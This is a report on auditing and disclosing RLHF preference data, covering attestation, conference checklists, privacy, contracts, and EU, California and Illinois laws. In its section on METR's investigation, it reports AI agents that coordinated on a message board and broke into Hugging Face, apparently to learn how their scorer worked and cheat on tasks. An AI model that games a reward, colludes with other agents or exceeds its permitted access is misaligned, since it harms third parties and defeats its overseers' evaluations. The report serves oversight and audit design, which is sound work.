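The signed report can prove that the auditor's code ran on a file with a certain hash, but the developer could have supplied a cleaned-up version of its data. To rule that out, the auditor needs separate proof that the developer trained the model on a file with the same hash. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, links two certificates in this way for software while keeping the source code private. One confirms that a program came from certain source code, and the other confirms that the same code passed an audit. The demonstration checked Python code for security faults and did not involve training data. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found attacks on these environments.

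### Honest labels

Even a complete chain of proofs covers only what happened after the developer hashed the data file. Before that, the developer could have reversed labels it disliked, discarded the labels from one group of labellers, or had a language model make choices and attributed them to people. The hash would still match, and the proof of training would still be valid.

An auditor who can see a sample of the records could have new labellers judge the same pairs. If they agreed with honest labels 72.6% of the time, the rate among InstructGPT's labellers, and the developer had reversed 10% of those labels, agreement would fall to 0.9 × 72.6% + 0.1 × 27.4%, or 68.1%. With 2,000 pairs the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the auditor would notice the drop. But the agreement rates of InstructGPT's two groups of labellers differed by about as much without any tampering, so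 the auditor couldn't tell reversed labels from a change of labellers without knowing what rate to expect. Relabelling would also miss AI-written labels that agree with people about as often as other people do. To establish who made the choices, the auditor would need evidence from the time of collection, such as signed records from the labelling company.

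## Publication rules, contracts and the reasons for keeping labels private

Research conferences seldom ask for evidence of who made the choices, and they do not insist on seeing the data. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted OpenAI's InstructGPT paper for its 2022 meeting without the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce the main results. In the paper's checklist, Ouyang and colleagues answered "No" when asked whether they had included these, and gave no reason. They also answered "No" on the full text of the labellers' instructions, which they called "very long", and on the labellers' hourly pay. They did print excerpts from the instructions and a survey of labeller satisfaction.

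### What conferences ask for

The current rules would probably still allow the paper. The older NeurIPS checklist combined two questions that the 2026 one asks separately: whether a paper discloses everything needed to reproduce its main results, as far as this affects its main claims, and whether its code and data are open. Authors may answer "No" to the question about open code and data, but reviewers will think less of a paper if the answer to the first question is "No", because authors must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility".

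For a new language model, NeurIPS accepts either access to the model or a way to rebuild it, such as open data or instructions for constructing the data set. The developer of a closed model may restrict access, for instance to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to verify the results. A company that sells access to its chatbot could satisfy this rule without releasing any labels. Outsiders could check how the chatbot behaves but not what the labellers preferred. OpenAI would at least have to explain its first "No" today, because NeurIPS now asks for a sentence or two of justification after every answer.

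Other venues differ mainly in how much they ask about labellers and whether they let authors show reviewers material without publishing it. The table covers the author instructions of three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the checklist of ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for Association for Computational Linguistics conferences.

| Venue | Code | Data | Labellers | Showing material to reviewers only |
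|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Encouraged | Encouraged for new data sets | Full instructions and pay | Reviewers must keep code and data confidential |
| ICML 2026 | Encouraged, and counts in the decision | Welcome if the authors have the right to share it | No specific question | Supplementary files become public if the paper is accepted |
| ICLR 2027 | Encouraged | Optional statement can describe how the authors processed it | Optional ethics statement | Possible for code, through a restricted link |
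| ACL conferences | Settings and software versions | Size, licence, contents and anonymization | Full instructions, recruitment, pay, consent and demographics | No specific provision |

ACL Rolling Review asks the most about labellers. In its Responsible NLP Checklist, authors should name the platform they recruited from, explain why the pay was adequate where the labellers live, and describe their basic demographics. A justified "No" to any of these is not grounds for rejection, but papers risk rejection without review if they systematically leave out both the information and the justification, or if their answers are wrong or misleading. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), its conferences publish the completed checklist with each accepted paper, starting with EMNLP 2025.

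A single yes-or-no answer can still mislead if a paper involved several labelling tasks. OpenAI released the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation but not those for the comparisons that trained the reward model. Authors who did this could answer "Yes" by pointing to the evaluation instructions, although the comparison instructions matter more to anyone rebuilding the model.

The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers applies the conference's code of ethics to internal data sets as well as public ones. Authors must pay labellers at least the local minimum wage, ask the people whose data they use for consent or explain why they couldn't, and assess how well the data represents the intended population. NeurIPS can investigate a paper after publication and revoke its published status, but reviewers who don't have the data must trust the authors on most of these points.

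The confidentiality rule lets a developer show reviewers labels without publishing them. NeurIPS accepts a compressed supplementary file of up to 100 megabytes, which reviewers may use only for reviewing. If each comparison took up 5 kilobytes (an invented figure), the file would hold 20,000 of them even without compression. This option is much less useful at ICML, which makes the file public if the paper is accepted. A paper can also be accepted without any reviewer opening the file, because ICML lets reviewers decide whether to consult supplementary material, and ICLR encourages them to but does not require it.

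Outsiders who try to repeat a published result can publish their work through the 2026 NeurIPS reproducibility track, which is for papers already accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Even in this track, NeurIPS strongly recommends that authors share their code but does not require it.

### Privacy of users and labellers

Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT came from customers, who wrote them to get work done. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that contained personally identifiable information, but filters like this catch names and phone numbers more easily than descriptions of events that identify someone. A request to soften a resignation letter may identify its writer to colleagues who read it. Withholding the prompts and releasing only the answers isn't enough, because a good answer often repeats the details.

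Privacy is therefore a sound reason to withhold raw customer data, and the NeurIPS code of ethics supports it. But privacy doesn't justify withholding the whole data set. Labellers wrote some of the prompts for InstructGPT's reward model, and publishing comparisons based on those prompts wouldn't expose any customer. A developer could also ask a group of users for permission to publish their data, or pay labellers to write new prompts for the same kinds of task. The published data would then cover a somewhat different mix of requests, which would make it less useful for rebuilding the model but not for studying how labellers choose.

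Labellers have their own interest in privacy. InstructGPT's comparisons sometimes involved controversial or sensitive topics, so a labeller's choices could reveal political or religious views. OpenAI thanked almost 40 labellers by name in the paper but did not disclose who made which choices.

Deleting names from the records mostly protects that connection, though the developer would also have to delete written comments, which can reveal who wrote them. Replacing each name with a fixed number is more useful to auditors, who could then tell one eccentric labeller from a general disagreement. It is also riskier, because anyone who recognized one of a labeller's choices could identify all the others. In a team of 40, demographic tables can also expose individuals. If only one labeller is over 60, the row for that age group shows that person's opinions.

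None of this explains why a developer would withhold the instructions or the rate of pay, which don't identify anyone.

### Cost and competition

Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000. At his estimates of $1 to $10 or more per human preference, this would buy at most 500,000 comparisons, and perhaps fewer than 50,000. He also thinks it likely that developers spend millions of dollars on preference data that never contributes to a finished model. A competitor who could download the useful data would avoid both the price and the failed attempts.

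The most serious practical objection to full release is that a rule forcing developers to publish everything might lead them to buy fewer human labels, or to stop publishing papers about the models trained on them.

The competitive reason for keeping labels private weakens with time. Preference data works best when the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models differ in how they write and in the mistakes they make. Comparisons of one company's 2023 answers should therefore be less useful to another company training a different model in 2026, and the first company is probably training a different model by then too. A developer could publish the labels when it retires the model. Old labels would still reveal some of what the developer wants from its models, and those aims may persist after the model is retired.

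A developer would lose even less by releasing discarded batches, but these could mislead auditors because they come disproportionately from the early weeks of a contract. An auditor who studied only those batches would find faults that the developer had already noticed and removed.

### Contracts with labelling companies

Lambert warns that the default terms of contracts with labelling companies often prohibit buyers from openly releasing the labels they paid for. A company could own its labels and still have promised the supplier not to publish them. ICML allows for this by welcoming data only from authors who have the right to submit it.

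The parties can change default terms before they sign, though. Nvidia published the HelpSteer2-Preference comparisons it had commissioned from Scale AI, so hiring a commercial labelling company does not by itself rule out publishing the data.

A buyer's chance of getting the right to publish probably depends heavily on its bargaining position. In Lambert's account, labelling companies have more demand than they can meet and give priority to customers with large budgets or influential names. They also want well-known customers for their reputation, and some have listed companies they never worked with. A university group with one small contract may have to accept the standard terms, while a leading AI company is much better placed to ask for the right to publish at least a sample. The contract is therefore a weaker excuse for the companies that hold most of the private data, unless they signed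 years ago and the supplier refuses to amend the terms.

Contracts can also restrict what labellers tell auditors. Labellers who have signed confidentiality agreements can't safely say whether they followed the written instructions or their supervisor's advice until the labelling company, and perhaps the developer, releases them. An agreement that lets an auditor read the records should therefore cover interviews too. The records also don't always match what the buyer ordered. Lambert reports that some suppliers delivered the agreed data only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

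### Misuse and contaminated tests

Some comparisons would be dangerous to publish. To teach a model to refuse, labellers compare answers to harmful requests, and at least one answer in a pair may contain working instructions. Anyone could also swap the chosen and rejected answers and run the same training code to get a reward model that favours the harmful ones.

Developers could remove these pairs and publish the rest. This would keep most of a general data set available but prevent outsiders from studying refusals, which many of them most want to examine. The harmlessness part of HH-RLHF already makes comparisons of this kind public, so developers would have to show that their own pairs are more dangerous. For truly hazardous material, such as answers about weapons, supervised inspection is better than either publication or complete secrecy.

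Another worry is that published records will end up in the training data of later models, which will then score well on those records because they were trained on them. This is a good reason to withhold test sets but a poor one to withhold training data, since developers don't normally test a model on records they trained it on. Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's data by customer, so that nobody whose prompts were in the training set also contributed to the validation or test sets. OpenAI could therefore have published the training set without exposing the other two. Publishing it would also have helped other researchers check whether their benchmarks overlapped with it.

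### What a partial release could contain

Most of these reasons are stronger objections to publishing the full data set than to releasing less. A developer could instead publish a sample with private and dangerous material removed, the labels without the prompts and answers (for example, "labeller 12 chose the second answer, high confidence"), or only aggregate statistics.

| Reason for withholding | Edited sample | Labels without texts | Aggregate statistics |
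|---|---|---|---|
| Users' privacy | Possible with labellers' own prompts or users' consent | Possible | Possible |
| Labellers' privacy | Possible without names and comments | Possible, with some risk from fixed numbers | Possible if no group is very small |
| Cost and competition | Possible if the sample is small | Possible, since nobody can train a model on them | Possible, though they may reveal priorities |
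| Contracts | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms, but easiest to negotiate |
| Misuse | Possible without the dangerous pairs | Possible | Possible |
| Contaminated tests | Possible from the training portion | Possible | Possible |

A small sample can answer some questions well. With 1,000 suitable pairs drawn at random, an auditor could estimate to within about 3 percentage points how often labellers chose the answer that agreed with the user. If each comparison cost $1 to $10, the developer would be giving away labels worth $1,000 to $10,000.

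The sample has to be random, because a developer who picks the pairs or edits them for privacy could leave out the embarrassing ones. The hashes described in the previous section offer some protection. The developer commits to the complete data set, the auditor then picks record numbers at random, and the developer has to produce those records or explain each refusal. Readers can at least count the refusals. If the developer refuses 300 of 1,000 records, the missing pairs could change the result by far more than the 3-point margin.

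If a developer released labels without the texts, an auditor could calculate how often labellers agreed, whether some were careless, and whether they favoured whichever answer appeared first. The auditor could not tell what qualities they preferred in an answer. The developer could partly fix this by adding a few measurements to each record, such as the length of both answers, the type of task and the model that wrote each answer. Auditors could then estimate how much an extra hundred words raised an answer's chance of winning.

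Developers have the least reason to withhold statistics about their labels. OpenAI published agreement rates for both groups of InstructGPT's labellers without exposing a customer or giving a competitor anything to train on. The number of comparisons, the share judged by an AI and the share in which the longer answer won would be just as safe to publish. If a contract forbids publishing even these, that is probably because nobody asked the supplier for an exception.

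### Labels written by another company's model

Using an AI judge avoids most of the privacy and safety problems, at least on the labellers' side, but another company's terms may restrict the developer. UltraFeedback, a public data set whose answers GPT-4 scored, is an example. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study whether models learn better when training accounts for how strong each preference is. The paper's NeurIPS checklist lists the version used as under the MIT licence, which lets people copy, change and sell the material with few conditions.

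That licence comes from whoever published the data set. The company that runs the judging model may have set its own conditions, such as forbidding customers to train a competing model on its output. The people who collected the scores could then be in breach of their agreement, even though the file carries a permissive licence. Whether the condition also binds someone who downloads the file without agreeing to it is a separate legal question. An academic group may decide the risk is small, but a company planning to sell the resulting model has more to lose and may prefer to pay for human labels or run an openly released judge.

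Researchers who use open weights still need to read the licence. Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama models under Meta's community licence, which they describe as permitting academic research. A commercial user would need to check whether the licence also permits their intended use.

NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review both ask authors to name the licence of any existing material they use and to give the terms of service of any website they scraped. Authors who repackage an older data set are asked to state both its original licence and the new one. ACL Rolling Review also asks authors who create data whether its intended use fits the conditions under which they obtained the source material. For an AI-labelled data set, an honest answer would have to mention the judging model's terms.

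Researchers who use AI labels also don't have to answer the questions about labellers. Chittepu and colleagues marked the item on instructions and pay as not applicable because they hired nobody. They did print their instructions to the language model that judged which of two preferences was stronger, including a worked example and a warning not to favour whichever came first. Readers therefore know more about the instructions given to this model than about those given to InstructGPT's labellers.

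### Whether findings based on private labels count as research

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that current rules are too lenient where the stakes are highest. Papers on image recognition usually come with code, weights and a fixed test set, but a claim that a powerful model is safe enough to release often comes with a summary and no method others could follow. One of their examples is the claim that RLHF reduces a model's toxic output by 80%. Checking it would require the training settings, the reward model, the starting model and the evaluation code, and they say developers almost never release the reward model or the evaluation code.

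Their proposal is for authors to list every safety claim in a paper and assign its evidence to one of three levels:

- **Public:** anyone can rerun the evaluation, and the claim has full standing.
- **Controlled:** a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material, and the claim has strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted:** nobody outside can examine it, and the claim may appear only as background, never as grounds for calling a model safe to release.

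Reviewers could challenge the level an author chose. The idea has a precedent. The Association for Computing Machinery can award a badge when reviewers have examined proprietary material, even if the public never sees it.

The proposal would do less for preference data than its title suggests. The materials listed for the toxicity claim do not include the labels, and the public level accepts substitutes for data sets. InstructGPT would also fall below the compute test's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. Ouyang and colleagues put the training of GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is about 3 × 10²³ calculations, or a thirtieth of the threshold, and their fine-tuning added less than 2%. A smaller model would come under the rule only if the paper dealt with dangerous capabilities or helped to justify a broad release, so most papers about training methods would be unaffected.

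Leaving out the labels makes sense for the toxicity claim, because an outsider has to run both models on the same prompts to find out whether toxicity fell, and the labels wouldn't help. The outsider would need the labels to check a claim about why it fell.

There is also a good case for publishing without data. The InstructGPT paper gave other researchers a method they could try on their own comparisons, and many did. It also reported unflattering results. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but the advantage disappeared without that instruction, and when told to be as biased as possible it was more toxic than a GPT-3 model of the same size. If NeurIPS had required the labels, OpenAI might well not have published the paper at all. NeurIPS seems to accept this reasoning when it tells authors that reproducibility can take different forms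 depending on the contribution.

Some of the paper's other findings are harder to accept on these terms. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and labellers clearly preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models. They concluded that public data sets do not reflect how people use language models, partly because about 57% of OpenAI's customers' requests called for open-ended writing. But OpenAI had hired the labellers, and the test prompts came from the same customer base as InstructGPT's training prompts, though from different customers. The finding is plausible and matters to anyone who has to replace private data with public data, but outsiders can't rerun the comparison on the original prompts or find out how much of InstructGPT's lead came from training on similar ones.

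The same difficulty arises when outside researchers use a closed model as a baseline. If a model trained with a new method on public labels does worse than a closed chatbot, the cause may be the method or the labels. Users can still see which model currently works better, but researchers learn very little about the method and may be unable to repeat the comparison once the company replaces the chatbot.

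The paper's explanation of one of InstructGPT's faults depends even more directly on the labels. The model sometimes answered a simple question by listing several possibilities when one answer was clearly right. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was partly because their instructions told labellers to reward humility about what the model knows, which taught the reward model to favour hedging. Anyone with the comparisons could start to test this in an afternoon by finding simple questions where only one answer hedged and counting how often the labellers chose it. A reviewer bound by confidentiality could do the same and publish only the count.

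## Disclosure laws and auditors' access to data

Only a law can compel a developer to disclose anything about its preference labels. The EU and California already require developers to publish a description of their training data, but these descriptions cover preference data only in outline. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire outside auditors. The Illinois law doesn't list training data among the materials an auditor can demand, so an auditor who wants to read the labels will have to argue that the audit requires it.

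### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, including developers who release their weights under open licences, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. The summary must cover every stage of training, including "model alignment and fine-tuning", so developers can't leave out preference data just because there is little of it or it came late in training. The detail required depends on where the data came from.

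| Source of the feedback | What the developer has to publish |
|---|---|
| Labellers it hired | That it used such data, with a narrative description |
| A private data set obtained from another company | The name if it is publicly known, otherwise the kind of content and the languages |
| Its own users | Whether it trained on their interactions with the model, and which of its services collected the data |
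| An AI judge | The judge's name if that model is on the market, otherwise some information about it |
| A public data set | A name and link if the set is large, otherwise a general description |

Comparisons by hired labellers fall under "other sources of data", the form's last category, along with material such as digitized paper documents. The form doesn't require developers to state how many comparisons there were, who the labellers were or what instructions they had. A sentence stating that paid contractors compared pairs of answers might be enough, though even that would give outsiders more information than the o3 system card did.

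A public data set counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of the same type, such as text, that the developer trained on. Preference data will almost never reach that share. For a developer that trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens, while 200,000 comparisons of 1,000 tokens each (invented figures) total 0.2 billion. The developer could therefore train on HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback without naming either.

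The form is more useful for AI feedback, because a replicator who knows which model judged the answers can often use the same one. But the developer doesn't have to publish the judge's instructions, and a replicator can't run the judge if it is the developer's own unreleased model. It is also unclear whether a reward model counts as an AI model whose output trains the policy. If it does, the developer may have to describe the reward model's training data in general terms, but only as far as people need to exercise their legal rights.

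Users' votes probably count as interactions with the model. If they do, the developer of an update like the flattering version of GPT-4o would have to tick "yes" and name the chatbot as the service that collected the votes. The developer would not have to disclose that the votes were used as a reward signal or how much weight they had.

Developers also report the total amount of training data, but only as one of three ranges. For text, these are less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion, so adding or removing all the preference data would hardly ever change the reported range. However, a developer that has already put a base model on the market can publish a separate summary for the tuned version, covering only the data used for tuning. The range and descriptions would then apply only to the demonstrations and feedback.

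The Commission deliberately left out most of these details, saying it wanted to protect commercially sensitive information about data sources and about exactly how developers curate data and train their models. It lists scientific research among the purposes of the summary, but the form mainly serves people who want to know whether a developer used their work or personal data. For example, it gives copyright holders a list of the websites that supplied the most text, but gives researchers no comparable information about labellers.

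### Enforcement and the documents the public doesn't see

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025, such as o3 and Claude 4, have until August 2027. If they can't recover some of the information without disproportionate effort, they may omit it and explain why.

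The AI Office can check whether a developer filled in the form correctly and demand corrections, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular piece of content. The Office is therefore more likely to demand corrections to a vague description of the labels than to an inaccurate one that looks complete.

The AI Act also requires technical documentation, which developers give to the AI Office on request and don't have to publish. Under Annex XI, the documentation covers the number of data points, their origin, how the developer selected and cleaned them, and how it looked for biases. Open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. An official could therefore find out how many comparisons a developer used, but the public can't. The documentation is the developer's own description of the data and doesn't include the records. The Commission can request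 further information it needs to assess compliance, which might in some cases include a sample of labels. Where the Act gives the Commission power to evaluate a model, it mentions access through an API and to source code, but not to training data.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI that is publicly available to Californians. It has applied since 1 January 2026, according to *xAI v. Bonta*, an article from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The law's main duty is to publish a "high-level summary of the datasets" used in development, addressing at least twelve topics, according to a court description quoted in Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

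Several of the disclosure topics in section 3111 of the state's Civil Code apply to preference data. The developer must state the number of data points, whether it bought or licensed the data, and whether and why it cleaned the data. If a data set has labels, the developer must describe the types of label. The statute counts fine-tuning as training, so a developer can't treat its preference comparisons as coming after training.

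In principle this gives the public a little more than the EU form does, because it covers the number of data points. But the number can be a general range, and "choices between two answers" would probably be enough to describe the labels. An outsider couldn't learn from either which answers the labellers preferred.

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued to stop the state enforcing the law. It claimed that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal district court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the court let xAI bring the case but found its trade-secret argument too abstract. To succeed, xAI had to show that the information it would have to disclose was in fact a trade secret. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that details about training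 data can never be one. A developer with unusual labelling instructions, for example, might have a stronger case than one objecting to a general summary.

xAI has appealed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a group that supports the law, said in the summer that it expected a decision later in 2026, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. Other supporters filed briefs in July. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), for instance, argues that the public needs to know more about how companies build these systems.

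The appeal matters for any stronger law that might follow. According to Lawfare, laws requiring companies to disclose information raise free-speech questions under the US Constitution, and the result can depend on how strictly the court reviews them. If the appeals court applies strict review to a requirement to publish a high-level summary, a state would find it harder to defend a law requiring developers to publish labelling instructions or rates of agreement.

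### Audits in Illinois

Unlike the two publication laws, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives outsiders a right of access. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only AI law in the United States that requires outside audits. A draft bill in Congress also proposes independent audits.

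The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's rules on managing catastrophic risks. The developer must publish a plan for assessing and reducing these risks, follow it, and publish a short report with each new model. The report includes the release date, intended uses and risk assessments, but not training data. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model helped someone build a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control.

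Auditors are entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. Whether that includes preference data will depend on what the developer promises in its plan. Suppose the developer writes that it uses labellers' comparisons to train the model to refuse requests about dangerous pathogens. An auditor could reasonably ask to see some of those comparisons, to check that they exist and that labellers did prefer the refusals, though the developer might reply that tests of the finished model are enough. If the developer promises only that the model will pass such tests, the auditor has a much weaker case for seeing the comparisons. An auditor who wanted to know whether labellers rewarded flattery would probably have no case, because ordinary flattery is not a catastrophic risk.

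The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses whom to hire each year, so an auditor has some reason to fear losing the next contract if it asks for more data than a competitor would.

The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The first reports should therefore show whether auditors saw any training data, unless developers redact that part.

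### Voluntary access

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets up independent verification organizations to assess AI models. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, describes the framework as voluntary. CIO Dive reports that a second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. These laws may make it easier to find a competent auditor and harder to present a consultant who favors the developer as an independent one. But a developer that doesn't want anyone to read its labels can stay out of the voluntary SB 813 framework.

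The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, as are the pledges Anthropic and OpenAI made that month to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. An embedded evaluator is better placed than a visiting auditor to learn which data sets exist and whom to ask about them. But a company can give an evaluator a desk and access to its models without letting them search its preference data. For the pledges to help with the questions in this report, the agreements would have to name the preference data, reward models and labelling instructions, and state who can refuse a request.

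### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

An outside review in 2026 shows how much the terms of an auditor's access matter. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

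OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board. It also provided about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions, including the unedited reasoning each agent wrote as it worked. The team established from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat on their tasks.

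The team had much less evidence about why the agents were inclined to behave this way. About 95% of them ran on an internal research model that the team could not query. OpenAI said it had also restricted its own researchers' access to the model. The team's main data sources did not include training data, and earlier incidents during training were out of scope. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate with others in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. Investigating this was also out of scope. To test it, the team would have needed the training tasks, the rewards and ideally a version of the model trained without them.

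METR's conclusions about what the agents did are much better supported than any explanation of how training led them to do it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigations of serious incidents, ideally by independent researchers, to establish how a model's motives arose from its training and deployment.

The access also changed during the review. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. After the team raised questions in its first report about how OpenAI had assembled the data sets, the company invited them back to clarify this and run more experiments. The team noted in its second report that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts on a third visit. The company seems to have cooperated, yet the first selection of data was inadequate. Auditors of preference data should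 expect the same problem and ask for time to return after they have seen what is missing.

The team also had too many transcripts to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. It made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time, and its analysis tended to reflect the agents' point of view. An auditor with half a million comparisons would also be tempted to have a language model search them. If that model had learned from the same labellers, it might not flag their biases as unusual.

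### What a random sample can show

An auditor who can't read everything can read a random sample. If a fraction p of the records have some defect, the chance that n random records include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 0.1% of a developer's comparisons reward an answer that reveals someone's private medical details. A random sample of 1,000 comparisons has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance.

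| Share of records with the defect | 1,000 records miss all of them | 3,000 records miss all of them | Records needed to reduce this to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Less than 0.01% of the time | Almost never | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 5% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 74% | About 30,000 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the share. By the same rule, an auditor who finds no defects in 3,000 random records can be fairly confident that the share is below 0.1%, but a data set of 500,000 comparisons could still contain almost 500 bad records. The fake documents in the auditing game made up 0.01% of the pretraining text, so a random sample of 1,000 would probably have missed them.

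These figures assume that the auditor recognizes every defect. If the auditor notices only half of them, checking 3,000 records is as good as checking 1,500 perfectly, and the chance of finding nothing rises from 5% to 22%. A medical detail may be easy to spot, but a labeller's mistake in a long mathematical proof is not.

Random sampling is also inefficient when the auditor has a good idea of where to look. Suppose a developer bought 100,000 comparisons in 20 weekly batches of 5,000, and 100 of them are defective, all from one week in which a supervisor gave labellers the wrong advice. A random sample of 1,000 of the whole set would miss the problem 37% of the time. If a former labeller tells the auditor which week it was, a random sample of just 150 records from that batch would miss it about 5% of the time. This is a strong reason to let auditors search the data and interview labellers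 as well as draw a sample.

### Who draws the sample

This arithmetic doesn't apply if the developer chooses the records, even without meaning to mislead. For example, it might draw the sample from a version of the data it had prepared for visitors.

The auditor should therefore pick the record numbers, using the hashed list described earlier. If neither side trusts the other to pick at random, they can agree on a method that turns the result of a future public lottery into record numbers.

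Limits on how many records a developer may withhold need to be tighter when the auditor is looking for a rare defect. A defect found in 0.1% of records should turn up about three times in a sample of 3,000. If the developer may withhold 2% of the sample for privacy, it can hold back 60 records, which is more than enough to hide all three. An auditor who only wanted to estimate how often labellers preferred the longer answer could tolerate that many missing records. When the defect is rare, the developer could at least let the auditor read the withheld records on its premises without copying them, or have someone both sides trust check them.

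Even a random sample can't reveal records missing from the list it was drawn from. METR dealt with a similar problem by comparing two sources. The team drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the agents' transcripts for the action that produced each one. They estimated that the agents in their data set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 is just large enough to support such a claim. If the team had found the sender of every sampled message, they could have concluded that the missing share was probably below about 3%.

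An auditor of preference data could do the same by picking comparisons at random from the labelling company's delivery records and looking for them in the developer's training file. Missing records aren't necessarily suspicious, because developers discard early batches for good reasons, but the auditor could ask for those reasons. The auditor could also look up training records in the delivery records to find labels that the developer attributes to people but that no labelling company supplied. The delivery records would be more independent than the two sources in METR's check, which both came from OpenAI, although a labelling company might hesitate to contradict a large customer.

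### Confidentiality and the freedom to publish

Developers are more willing to show sensitive data to someone who can't publish it. The public then has to trust the auditor without seeing the evidence, and sometimes without seeing the full conclusions.

METR let OpenAI redact its report, and in return could open it with its own statement on whether the redactions mattered. OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the investigation in general, but kept the right to redact anything else that wasn't public. It limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had over a hundred, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the internal model. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important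 to METR's conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected that a report a company can edit shouldn't be called independent, because the company can also refuse to invite the same people again. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its main claims.

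The objection is fair, but it applies more to some findings than others. An editor can soften a description of an agent's motives without making any sentence false, but a count is harder to soften if the auditor fixed the question and method beforehand. If an auditor announces that they will read 3,000 random comparisons and count those in which labellers rewarded a false statement, the developer can suppress the number but can't easily soften it, and readers will notice if it never appears.

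The Illinois law gives the developer more control over the published version than METR's agreement did in one important respect. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a copy of the report, and may make redactions needed to protect, for example, trade secrets and cybersecurity. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, but the provisions on the report don't require the auditor's opinion of the redactions. The state can't easily check the redactions itself because, as DLA Piper points out, no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards.

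Before seeing any data, an auditor could ask for a contract that always allows them to publish the question, how they drew the sample, how many records they read, how many the developer refused, the resulting counts, and whether any redaction changed the conclusions. The developer could keep control over quotations and technical details. If the developer didn't want the auditor to take notes on individual records, secured hardware could do the counting.
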